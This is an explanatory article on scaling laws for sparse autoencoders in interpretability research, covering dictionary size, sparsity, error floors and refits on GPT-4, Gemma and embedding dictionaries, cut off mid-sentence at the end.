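# Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders: dictionary size, sparsity, compute and reconstruction

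## What does a scaling law for a sparse autoencoder describe?

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that approximates the internal activity of another neural network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work inside, use it because many of the directions match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. A scaling law for sparse autoencoders is a curve, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates the quality of this approximation to the size of the dictionary, the number of directions in each sum, and the amount of computation used in training. A related kind of law describes how large a dictionary must be to contain a direction for a given concept.

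Olshausen and Field learned a sparse dictionary from natural images in 1996, and the method became a standard tool of image processing. Dictionaries became much larger in 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one of 16 million directions on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one of 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of that year. These runs cost too much to repeat at many settings, so both groups extrapolated from smaller runs to choose settings for the larger ones.

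### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers, called the token's activation, and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both sublayers add their output to the current vector, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes. The running total is called the residual stream, and the GPT-4 and Claude dictionaries both take their activations from it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The network that supplies the activations is called the subject model.

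Single neurons in such a network tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis is that there are more such directions than dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A readout along one direction therefore also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is usually small if most concepts are absent from most tokens.

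In the simplest case, two concepts share one dimension. Suppose a positive number means that the text is in French and a negative number means that it is computer code. We can read off each concept by ignoring values of the wrong sign, which fails only on text that is both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows more generally that as two concepts sharing one dimension become rarer, a readout that discards negative values recovers both almost perfectly, whereas no linear readout recovers more than half of the variance of each.

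It is less certain how far this picture applies to large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed it, used very small artificial networks and cautioned that it was unclear what generalises to real ones. The scaling laws do not depend on the answer, because one can measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations whether or not the subject model uses its directions.

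### Encoding and decoding

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ dimensions. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation by a matrix with $n$ rows to get $n$ scores. The function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of them to zero. Each of the $n$ units is a latent, and the entries of $z$ are the latents' activation values. On the right, the decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ over a large body of text.

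Many papers call a latent a "feature", which can be confusing because the word also means the concept researchers hope the latent represents. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two and point out that the person who trains a dictionary chooses its width. Training a dictionary with thirty million latents therefore does not establish that the subject model has thirty million concepts.

### Measures

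The dictionary size $n$, also called the width, is the total number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and some architectures fix it at a chosen value $k$. Gao and colleagues trained one dictionary on GPT-2 small with $n = 131{,}072$ and $k = 32$, which gives about 171 latents for every dimension of the residual stream and activates one latent in 4,096 on each token. A reconstruction error means little without the corresponding L0, because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active and becomes close to trivial once their number approaches $d$.

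Reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. To make it readable, Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

A normalised error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean. Explained variance is one minus the normalised error. Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which corresponds to a normalised error of at most 0.35.

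Not all papers normalise this way, so comparing their errors directly can mislead. Templeton and colleagues rescale activations so that the average squared length of $x$ equals $d$, while *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) rescales them to a mean square of one. An error in such units is a share of the squared length, which includes the mean activation as well as the variation around it. If the mean accounts for half of the squared length, a normalised error of 0.20 by the formula above becomes 0.10 for the same dictionary.

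Using a different constant in the denominator multiplies the whole curve by the same factor, which changes the level of a scaling law but not its exponent. Two other differences are harder to correct for. First, Gao and colleagues scale every activation to the same length before training, which gives all tokens equal weight, whereas with a single scale factor for the whole dataset, tokens with long activations can dominate the error. Second, the "loss" in the scaling laws of Templeton and colleagues is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and this sum has no direct counterpart in the curves for GPT-4.

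Some latents are dead, meaning they have not activated over a long sample, usually 10 million tokens, so they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% dead at 1 million latents, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which leaves roughly 12 million alive in the largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents by starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. The $n$ on the horizontal axis of a scaling plot includes dead latents, so a curve can flatten simply because training left part of the dictionary dead.

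Downstream loss measures how well the subject model still predicts the next token on ordinary text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ at the chosen layer. Some papers convert this into "loss recovered", a fraction that places the result on a scale from a deliberately damaged model to the intact one. The fraction depends on how the model is damaged. Gao and colleagues object that setting the residual stream to zero does so much harm that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores that use this zero baseline with scores that use the mean activation.

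### Architectures

The architectures below differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in what the training loss penalises. The transcoder also has a different target.

The oldest design uses ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its training loss adds an L1 penalty, a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of all latent activations, to push most of them to zero.

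TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 is therefore exactly $k$, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the $B \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection. Otherwise, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a token's latents would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

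JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. The penalty counts active latents, however strongly they activate. Because this count has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient near the threshold.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a component, usually an MLP sublayer, from that component's input. This version works within one layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder as also contributing to the predicted outputs of all later MLP sublayers.

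These choices affect what a scaling curve measures. The L1 penalty falls when a latent's activation shrinks, even if the set of active latents stays the same. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction, with unit length, and its true strength is $a$. Training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which for $a > \lambda/2$ is $z = a - \lambda/2$. The reconstruction is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$ even though the dictionary is correct, and adding more latents of the same kind does not remove this error.

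A penalty also makes L0 hard to hold constant. The same $\lambda$ can produce a different L0 when $n$ changes, so one must search for a new coefficient or interpolate between runs, as Gao and colleagues did for their baselines. With TopK, one can fix $k$ and vary only $n$, but every token then gets $k$ latents. BatchTopK lets the number vary by token. In one BatchTopK dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The low counts were mostly on the marker that opens a text, where there is little to represent.

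### Power laws, exponents and floors

A power law in dictionary size has the form

$$E(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the error, $A$ a constant and $\alpha$ the exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\log E = \log A - \alpha \log n$, the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. This is why papers plot such data on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much the error falls each time the dictionary size $n$ doubles. If $\alpha = 0.16$, doubling $n$ multiplies the error by $2^{-0.16} \approx 0.895$, which reduces it by about 10.5%. A tenfold increase reduces it by about 31%. Halving the error takes $1/0.16 = 6.25$ doublings, which makes the dictionary about 76 times as large. The ratio is the same at every size, so going from 1,000 latents to 2,000 reduces the error by the same percentage as going from 10 million to 20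 million, though the larger step takes far more compute.

Measured curves often bend away from the straight line and flatten. The usual remedy is a constant:

$$E(n) = e + A\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $e$ is the error floor, or irreducible loss, which the error approaches as $n$ grows. The exponent now describes only how the error above the floor shrinks as latents are added. If the total error is 0.30, the floor is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is still 0.16, doubling $n$ reduces the error above the floor from 0.20 to 0.179 and the total to 0.279, a fall of 7%. The exponent therefore can't be used to work out how much the total error will fall unless the floor is also reported. Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved their fits, and in their fuller law both the floor and the steepness in $n$ depend on $k$.

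None of these relationships has been proved mathematically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a power law as a local empirical model because different ranges of scale can have different slopes. A fitted floor is even weaker evidence, because it describes dictionaries larger than any in the data.

### The loan from language-model pretraining

The framework comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and found that prediction loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computation. The exponent for parameters was about 0.076, so doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Later work added a constant to these pure power laws for a better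 fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, and the error floor in the dictionary literature comes from that constant.

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute, and concluded that it is best to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. Hoffmann and colleagues studied the same problem in 2022. According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), they wrote the loss as a function of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, approximated training compute as $6ND$ operations, and looked for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

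There are two kinds of scaling law for sparse autoencoders. One gives the error after training to convergence, when the loss at a fixed dictionary size $n$ has stopped improving, regardless of how much compute that takes. The other gives the compute-optimal loss, which is the lowest loss that a fixed amount of training compute can reach with the best choice of $n$ and training length. The same dictionary size can have different errors under the two laws because a compute-optimal run may stop while its latents are still improving.

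Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard measure of a good dictionary, but they had observed that dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable latents. They therefore used the loss as a proxy for quality, which let them choose a dictionary with existing methods for tuning neural networks. Researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is.

Training compute is also simple enough for the method to work. To find which latents should be active on a token, the encoder must compute a score for every latent, and each score takes $d$ multiplications, for a total of $n \times d$ per token. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents, this is about 101 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. The decoder uses only the 32 active directions, which takes about 25,000 multiplications.

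A naive program would do the whole calculation densely, including the inactive latents. The dictionary has $2nd$ weights, about 201 million, which is more than twice the roughly 85 million that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-2 small without its embeddings. By their estimate of six operations per weight per token, training takes $12nd$ operations per token. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the inactive latents everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which takes $2nd$ operations per token. This explains the theoretical reduction in compute of up to six times that they report.

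Training compute per token is proportional to $nd$, where $n$ is the number of latents and the subject model fixes $d$. Total training compute, excluding the compute used to run the subject model and produce the activations, is therefore proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the number of latents means halving the number of tokens.

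## How does error fall with more latents and more active latents?

When every dictionary is trained to convergence, the remaining choices are the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token, $k$. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries to convergence on GPT-4 over a grid of values of $n$ and $k$, and fitted one formula for the error as a function of both.

### The GPT-4 runs

Gao and colleagues took activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4's layers. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many concepts but not so late that it mainly serves next-token prediction. They used the TopK architecture, and their plot of the joint law shows $k$ = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 for dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents.

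Whether a run converges depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The largest rate at which runs still converged shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary 32 times as large needs a rate about 5.7 times smaller. At a rate chosen for small dictionaries, large ones would fail to converge, and the error curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to how many latents it takes to reconstruct the activations. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate and the dictionary size together. In one sweep from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, runs took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge.

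Gao and colleagues left their dictionary of 16 million latents out of the series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so the formula is fitted to dictionaries more than a hundred times smaller. They also warn that their individual fits are noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse grid of learning rates.

### Reading the formula

The fitted law is

$$L(n,k)=\exp\big(a+b_k\ln k+b_n\ln n+g\,\ln k\,\ln n\big)+\exp\big(z+h\ln k\big),$$

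where $L$ is the normalised error. It is easier to read as a power law in $n$ whose constant, exponent and floor all depend on $k$:

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-w(k)}+B(k),$$

$$A(k)=0.607\,k^{0.26},\qquad w(k)=0.017+0.042\ln k,\qquad B(k)=0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the removable error, the part that more latents can remove, and $w(k)$ is the width exponent. The second term is the error floor.

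| Coefficient | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −0.50 | the level of the removable error |
| $b_k$ | 0.26 | how fast $A(k)$ grows with $k$ |
| $b_n$ | −0.017 | the width exponent at $k=1$, with its sign reversed |
| $g$ | −0.042 | how much the width exponent grows with $\ln k$ |
| $z$ | −1.32 | the level of the floor, 0.267 at $k=1$ |
| $h$ | −0.085 | how fast the floor falls with $k$ |

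The positive $b_k$ is confusing at first, because it seems to mean that more active latents increase the error. But $A(k)$ is the removable error extrapolated down to a dictionary with a single latent, which nobody would train. To see the effect of $k$ at a realistic size, collect the terms in $k$ instead of those in $n$. The removable error is then proportional to

$$k^{\,0.26-0.042\ln n}.$$

This exponent is negative when $n$ is above about 490, and every dictionary in the experiment is far larger than that. At 8,192 latents the exponent is −0.118, so doubling $k$ cuts the removable error by 8%. At 131,072 latents it is −0.235, so doubling $k$ cuts it by 15%. The floor also falls by about 6% per doubling of $k$ at every dictionary size.

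The coefficient $g$, which Gao and colleagues write as γ, accounts for most of the width exponent. Without it, the exponent would be 0.017 at every $k$, and halving the removable error would take a dictionary about $5\times10^{17}$ times as large. Since $w(k)=-(b_n+g\ln k)$ and $g$ is negative, the exponent rises by about 0.029 each time $k$ doubles. On logarithmic axes, the line for the removable error is therefore steeper at $k=256$ than at $k=32$. The same product term makes extra active latents help a large dictionary more than a small one, as the two percentages above show.

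### Worked values

For $k=32$ and $n=131{,}072$, the width exponent is $0.017+0.042\ln 32=0.017+0.042\times3.466=0.163$. The constant $A(32)$ is 1.493, and $131{,}072^{-0.163}$ is 0.147, so the removable error is 0.220. Adding the floor $B(32)$, which is 0.199, gives a predicted error of 0.419, so the dictionary should explain about 58% of the variance.

To halve the removable error at this $k$, $n$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.163}$, or about 71. The same calculation gives the values in the other rows.

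| $k$ | Width exponent | Growth in $n$ that halves the removable error | Floor | Removable error at $n=131{,}072$ | Total error at $n=8{,}192$ | Total error at $n=131{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 71× | 0.199 | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.419 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 37× | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.506 | 0.374 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 23× | 0.177 | 0.159 | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 16× | 0.167 | 0.135 | 0.437 | 0.302 |
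| 512 | 0.279 | 12× | 0.157 | 0.115 | 0.406 | 0.272 |

These totals lie in about the same range as the errors in the published plot, whose axis has marks from 0.3 to 0.6. The last digits are unreliable because Gao and colleagues round the coefficients to two or three figures. That rounding alone could move the factor of 71 anywhere between 67 and 75, and the error of 0.419 between 0.41 and 0.43, and noise in the fit adds further uncertainty.

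In the table, raising the number of active latents $k$ from 32 to 64 at $n=131{,}072$ total latents lowers the predicted error from 0.419 to 0.374. With $k$ still at 32, reaching 0.374 would take about four times as many total latents. Matching the predicted error at $k=256$ would take about 108 times as many, or 14 million, which is far outside the range of the data.

Adding active latents is therefore an efficient way to reduce error. But someone who wants to know what a dictionary finds in one token has to look at 32 latents in the first case and 256 in the second, and the purpose of sparsity is to keep that number small.

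The floor makes the total error fall more slowly than the third column suggests. Doubling $n$ from 131,072 lowers the total by less than 6% at $k=32$ and by 7% at $k=256$.

### Why more active latents make the curve steeper

Gao and colleagues report the steepening without deriving it, but a counting argument at least gives the right direction. On each token, the encoder picks a set of $k$ latents out of $n$. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, doubling $n$ multiplies the number of possible sets by about $2^k$, because each of the $k$ places has twice as many candidates. This factor is about $2^{32}$ at $k=32$ and $2^{256}$ at $k=256$, so doubling the dictionary widens the encoder's choice far more when more latents are active.

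The effect is smaller than this argument implies, though. If the benefit were proportional to the number of places, the width exponent would grow in proportion to $k$, but it grows only with the logarithm of $k$. An eightfold increase in $k$, from 32 to 256, raises the exponent by about half. A likely reason is that TopK fills the places in order of score, so the later ones mostly go to latents with small activations, where a better choice of direction removes little error.

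The $k$ in the law is also the value used in training, and each line in the joint law needs its own training runs. A dictionary trained at $k=32$, for example, can't be used to read off the errors for much larger $k$ by letting more latents through. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ after training, the error kept falling for values slightly above the trained $k$ and then became substantially worse, which they interpret as a kind of overfitting to $k$. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many active latents and given one-eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly increased the error at the original $k$.

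### When k approaches the activation dimension

In a space of $d$ dimensions, a weighted sum of $d$ linearly independent directions can reproduce any vector exactly. Once the number of active latents $k$ gets close to $d$, a dictionary can reconstruct well with nearly the same latents active on every token, so adding latents to the dictionary stops reducing the error.

The formula cannot express this because it does not include $d$. At $k=768$ it gives a floor of 0.15 and a width exponent of 0.30, even for a subject model with 768-dimensional activations, where the true error could be zero for any $n \ge 768$.

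GPT-2 small is such a model, and Gao and colleagues used it to look for the point where the law stops holding. A dictionary can drift towards a solution resembling principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the few directions along which data vary most and uses them for every data point. To detect this, they measured how often the 768 most frequently active latents were active. Dictionaries with many dense latents, meaning latents that are active on many data points, began to appear around $k=256$ and were especially common at $k=512$. The trend of error against $k$ also bent in this range. At $k=512$, error became much less sensitive to $n$, although the formula predicts the steepest curve there.

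On that model, the law therefore stops holding when $k$ reaches roughly a third of the activation dimension. The GPT-4 series also goes up to $k=512$, but GPT-4's activations presumably have many more dimensions, so the same $k$ is a smaller fraction of them.

### Fits on text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search engines use such vectors to find passages with similar meaning. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK dictionaries on 1,536-dimensional embeddings from an OpenAI model. The embeddings represented 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. For each $k$, they fitted the error as a power law in the number of latents, with no floor, using dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 latents. They also fitted the error against training compute $C$,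 measured in floating-point operations.

| $k$ | Astrophysics | Computer science | Against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$ | $0.67\,n^{-0.13}$ | $3.84\,C^{-0.11}$ |
| 32 | $0.49\,n^{-0.13}$ | $0.56\,n^{-0.14}$ | $5.25\,C^{-0.13}$ |
| 64 | $0.46\,n^{-0.15}$ | $0.60\,n^{-0.17}$ | $8.03\,C^{-0.16}$ |
| 128 | $0.31\,n^{-0.13}$ | $0.51\,n^{-0.18}$ | $2.80\,C^{-0.13}$ |

O'Neill and colleagues summarise the exponents as ranging from 0.12 to 0.18 and increasing with $k$. That increase holds in computer science, but in astrophysics the exponent rises to 0.15 at $k=64$ and then drops back to 0.13, and the compute exponent has the same dip. The astrophysics errors at $k=128$ are uneven, rising from 0.1033 with 4,608 latents to 0.1048 with 6,144, although the larger dictionary should have a lower error. With five dictionary sizes per line, one bad run can shift an exponent by this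 much, so the dip is weak evidence against the steepening that Gao and colleagues found.

These exponents describe the total error, while the 0.163 to 0.279 in the GPT-4 table describe only the removable part. For a fair comparison, one can compute the total error from the GPT-4 law at 3,072 and 12,288 latents and take the slope between the two points on logarithmic axes. The slope is about 0.10 at $k=32$ and 0.14 at $k=128$, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 and 0.13 to 0.18 for the embeddings. The agreement is fairly close considering how different the vectors are.

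The lack of an error floor in the astrophysics fit is also consistent with the GPT-4 fit. Over a fourfold range of $n$, the local slope of the GPT-4 curve at $k=32$ changes only from 0.109 to 0.101, and the scatter in the astrophysics runs would hide a bend that small.

With 32 active latents out of 6,144, the error on both sets of abstracts is about 0.16, less than a third of what the GPT-4 law predicts for an autoencoder of that size. Abstracts from a single field vary much less than the text GPT-4 processes, and O'Neill and colleagues expect embeddings of general text to need larger dictionaries.

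No latents were dead at the end of training, so $n$ is the number of latents in use. O'Neill and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, about 13,200 with 1,024 abstracts per step, which is 50 or so passes through the astrophysics abstracts and 88 through the computer science ones. The curves therefore measure error after a long training run on repeated data, which may differ from the error at convergence on fresh data.

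The compute fits have the same form. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 31% at $k=64$ and about 22% at $k=16$.

### Formal languages

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers far smaller than GPT-4, with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations. They were trained on three artificial languages whose grammars are completely known: correctly matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences with a subject, verb and object. The dictionaries had 128 to 1,024 latents. Under top-$k$ sparsity, the error after a fixed number of training steps fell as a power law in the number of latents.

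A power law appears even in this small system, so the pattern does not depend on the enormous variety of concepts in web text. The result is weaker evidence about the coefficients. With a fixed number of steps, the larger dictionaries may stop further from convergence, which would make the curve too shallow. Menon and colleagues also used $k$ as high as 128, the full dimension of the activations, where the joint law should no longer apply.

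Their results also depended heavily on details that the law leaves out. They generated text with the subject model, using the reconstruction in place of its activations, and counted how often the output obeyed the grammar. For arithmetic expressions and top-$k$ dictionaries, the output obeyed it 99.9% of the time on average without normalisation, and 0% when they normalised both the input and the reconstruction. A curve fitted under one of these settings would not help predict results under the other.

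### Refits on open models

Few groups can repeat the GPT-4 experiment, but many dictionaries for open models are available to download. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They kept the form of the joint law but fitted it separately at each of the two models' 68 layers, and found that the width exponent varies from layer to layer.

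The collection was not designed for scaling studies. At most layers it offers only two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger. Two points determine a slope but cannot reveal a bend, so the six coefficients of the full law have no unique solution there. Zaher and colleagues therefore dropped the floor and fitted the remaining four:

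$$\ln L = a + b_n\ln n + b_k\ln k + g\,\ln n\,\ln k.$$

They fitted the version with a floor at only six layers in each model, where the collection has at least three dictionary sizes. They interpolated between the available dictionaries to compare layers at the same L0, usually 50.

They point out that fitting a power law without a floor gives too small an exponent whenever a floor exists. For example, the law fitted to GPT-4 with a floor has a width exponent of 0.18 at $k=50$. It predicts errors of 0.480 at 16,384 latents and 0.390 at 131,072. A power law without a floor fitted to those two predictions has an exponent of only 0.10, so two different exponents can describe the same curve.

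*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) is another refit, but it holds sparsity fixed and models the joint effect of dictionary size and the diversity of the training activations. It therefore doesn't test $g$, because that would require several values of $k$.

### One active latent and unlimited width

The joint law predicts error at a given $k$, but lowering that error is not a goal in itself. Gao and colleagues give the counterexample of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$. For every possible activation, some latent points in its direction, and the encoder only has to select that latent and scale it. Reconstruction is then perfect at the greatest possible sparsity.

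Such a dictionary only lists activations, without showing what they have in common. A French sentence about tax law and a French sentence about football would each activate a single, different latent. Neither latent would stand for French, so nothing in the dictionary would connect the two sentences.

The formula fails in the limit of infinitely many latents. At $k=1$ it gives an error floor of 0.267, but the true limit is zero. This is not surprising, because $k=1$ is far below the fitted range, but the same problem occurs at larger $k$. At $k=32$ the fitted floor is 0.199, yet an infinitely wide dictionary could also reach zero error there by putting the whole activation on one latent and setting the other 31 to zero. A floor in the fit therefore doesn't mean that the error has a floor in principle.

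If activations were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, a sparse autoencoder would need more than $10^{150}$ latents to reconstruct each one to within an error of 0.4 using a single latent. Real activations are far less spread out, but the number gives an idea of how far actual dictionaries are from the limit of an infinite dictionary.

A milder version of the effect occurs at every dictionary size. Identifying one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, and one out of 16.8 million takes 24. With the same $k$, the larger dictionary therefore conveys more information about each token, so it can reconstruct better even if its latents are no closer to the concepts the subject model uses. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to comparing errors across dictionary sizes, and it applies to every curve of error against $n$, including their own.

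## Why does the fitted error level off above zero?

The law for GPT-4 has a floor of 0.199 at $k=32$, although an unlimited dictionary could reproduce every activation exactly. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor. A floor makes sense in language modelling because text is partly unpredictable, but an autoencoder only has to output the vector it receives.

Adding a constant improved the fits for both the runs to convergence and the compute-optimal runs. This shows that the curves bend, but it doesn't explain why.

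### Noise and the spectrum of structure

One possible cause is that some of the activity has no structure for a dictionary to learn. To see how error would scale on such activity, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with $k=32$ on 768-dimensional vectors of Gaussian random numbers. As the dictionary grew, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers the error by less than 3% on the noise and by 16% on the activations. No direction recurs in random data, so an extra latent helps only when it lies slightly closer to some vectors than the existing latents do.

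The sum of a structured error and a noise error can look like a single power law with a floor, even if neither part has one. Suppose the structured part contributes 0.30 to the error at 8,192 latents and noise contributes 0.20, and each falls as a power law with its own exponent. At 131,072 latents, they contribute 0.146 and 0.179. A curve with a floor of 0.13 and an exponent of 0.23 passes through the total errors at 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, but both parts would keep falling toward zero as latents were added.

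Gao and colleagues hypothesize that activations contain a spectrum of components, from structured ones to pure noise, and that components with less structure have shallower exponents. They say that they don't fully understand the floor. The experiment supports the idea that noise would flatten the curve, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's activations contain much noise.

### How a floor hides part of the exponent

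For a fixed $k$, the joint law has the form $L = A\,n^{-w}+B$, with width exponent $w$ and floor $B$. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of this curve at a given $n$ is

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln n}=w\cdot\frac{A\,n^{-w}}{A\,n^{-w}+B}.$$

The apparent exponent is therefore the width exponent times the share of the error that more latents can remove. At $k=32$ and $n=131{,}072$, the removable error is 0.220 out of 0.419, or 52%, so a width exponent of 0.163 appears as 0.086. At 10 million latents, the removable share is 35% and the apparent exponent drops to 0.057. The exponent from a straight-line fit therefore depends on which dictionary sizes are in the sample.

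This bias also distorts comparisons between layers. Two layers with the same width exponent of 0.16 and the same removable error of 0.20, but with floors of 0.10 and 0.30, have apparent exponents of 0.107 and 0.064. Someone who fitted both without a floor would conclude that extra latents help much less at the second layer, even though they remove the same amount of error at both. Zaher and colleagues therefore call their floorless exponents for the Gemma 2 models "effective".

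### Why two or three sizes cannot settle the floor

Determining a floor takes at least three dictionary sizes, so not every fit can include one. With only two sizes, some exponent fits both points exactly for any floor below the smaller error.

The GPT-4 law at $k=32$ predicts errors of 0.507 at 16,384 latents and 0.419 at 131,072. Each row below fits both values.

| Assumed floor | Exponent of the removable error | Predicted error at 1,048,576 latents |
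|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.092 | 0.346 |
| 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.350 |
| 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.356 |
| 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.368 |

A third dictionary, with a million latents, would determine the floor, but not reliably, because the predictions in the last column are so close together. Training noise can easily change the largest dictionary's measured error by 1%. If the true floor is 0.199, a measurement 1% too high gives a fitted floor of 0.24 and an exponent of 0.19, while one 1% too low gives 0.15 and 0.14.

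At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues fitted a floor, they had up to seven dictionary sizes and interpolated the errors at nine values of L0 between 16 and 192. Before fitting, they removed points that looked unreliable, including those where the error rose with $n$ or the local exponent became steeper. A power law with a floor can only get shallower as $n$ grows, so removing points where the exponent became steeper discards some of the data that would count against a floor. The larger Gemma dictionaries also had different training budgets from the smaller ones. If training stopped too early for the largest dictionaries, the curve would flatten even without a floor.

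### Splitting the error

Instead of inferring the cause from the shape of the curve, one can examine the error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for public dictionaries trained on the Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. For each dictionary they looked for the matrix $M$ that best predicts the error vector from the activation:

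$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Mx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat{x}-Mx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The split exists because a missing latent leaves error that is linear in the activation $x$. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for French, and the French direction is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction then lacks the French part of $x$, and a matrix that projects $x$ onto the French direction recovers that part exactly. But if the encoder activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths, the error jumps as latents switch on and off, and a single matrix cannot reproduce those jumps.

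Engels and colleagues fitted $M$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary, and the percentage fell as $n$ or L0 grew. They also checked whether $M$ was only correcting for reconstructions that were too short, since those in the Gemma collection are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the cosine similarity between $Mx$ and $x$ would be close to 1, but it was around 0.5.

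The most detailed results come from layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents and an L0 near 60. There the normalised error followed

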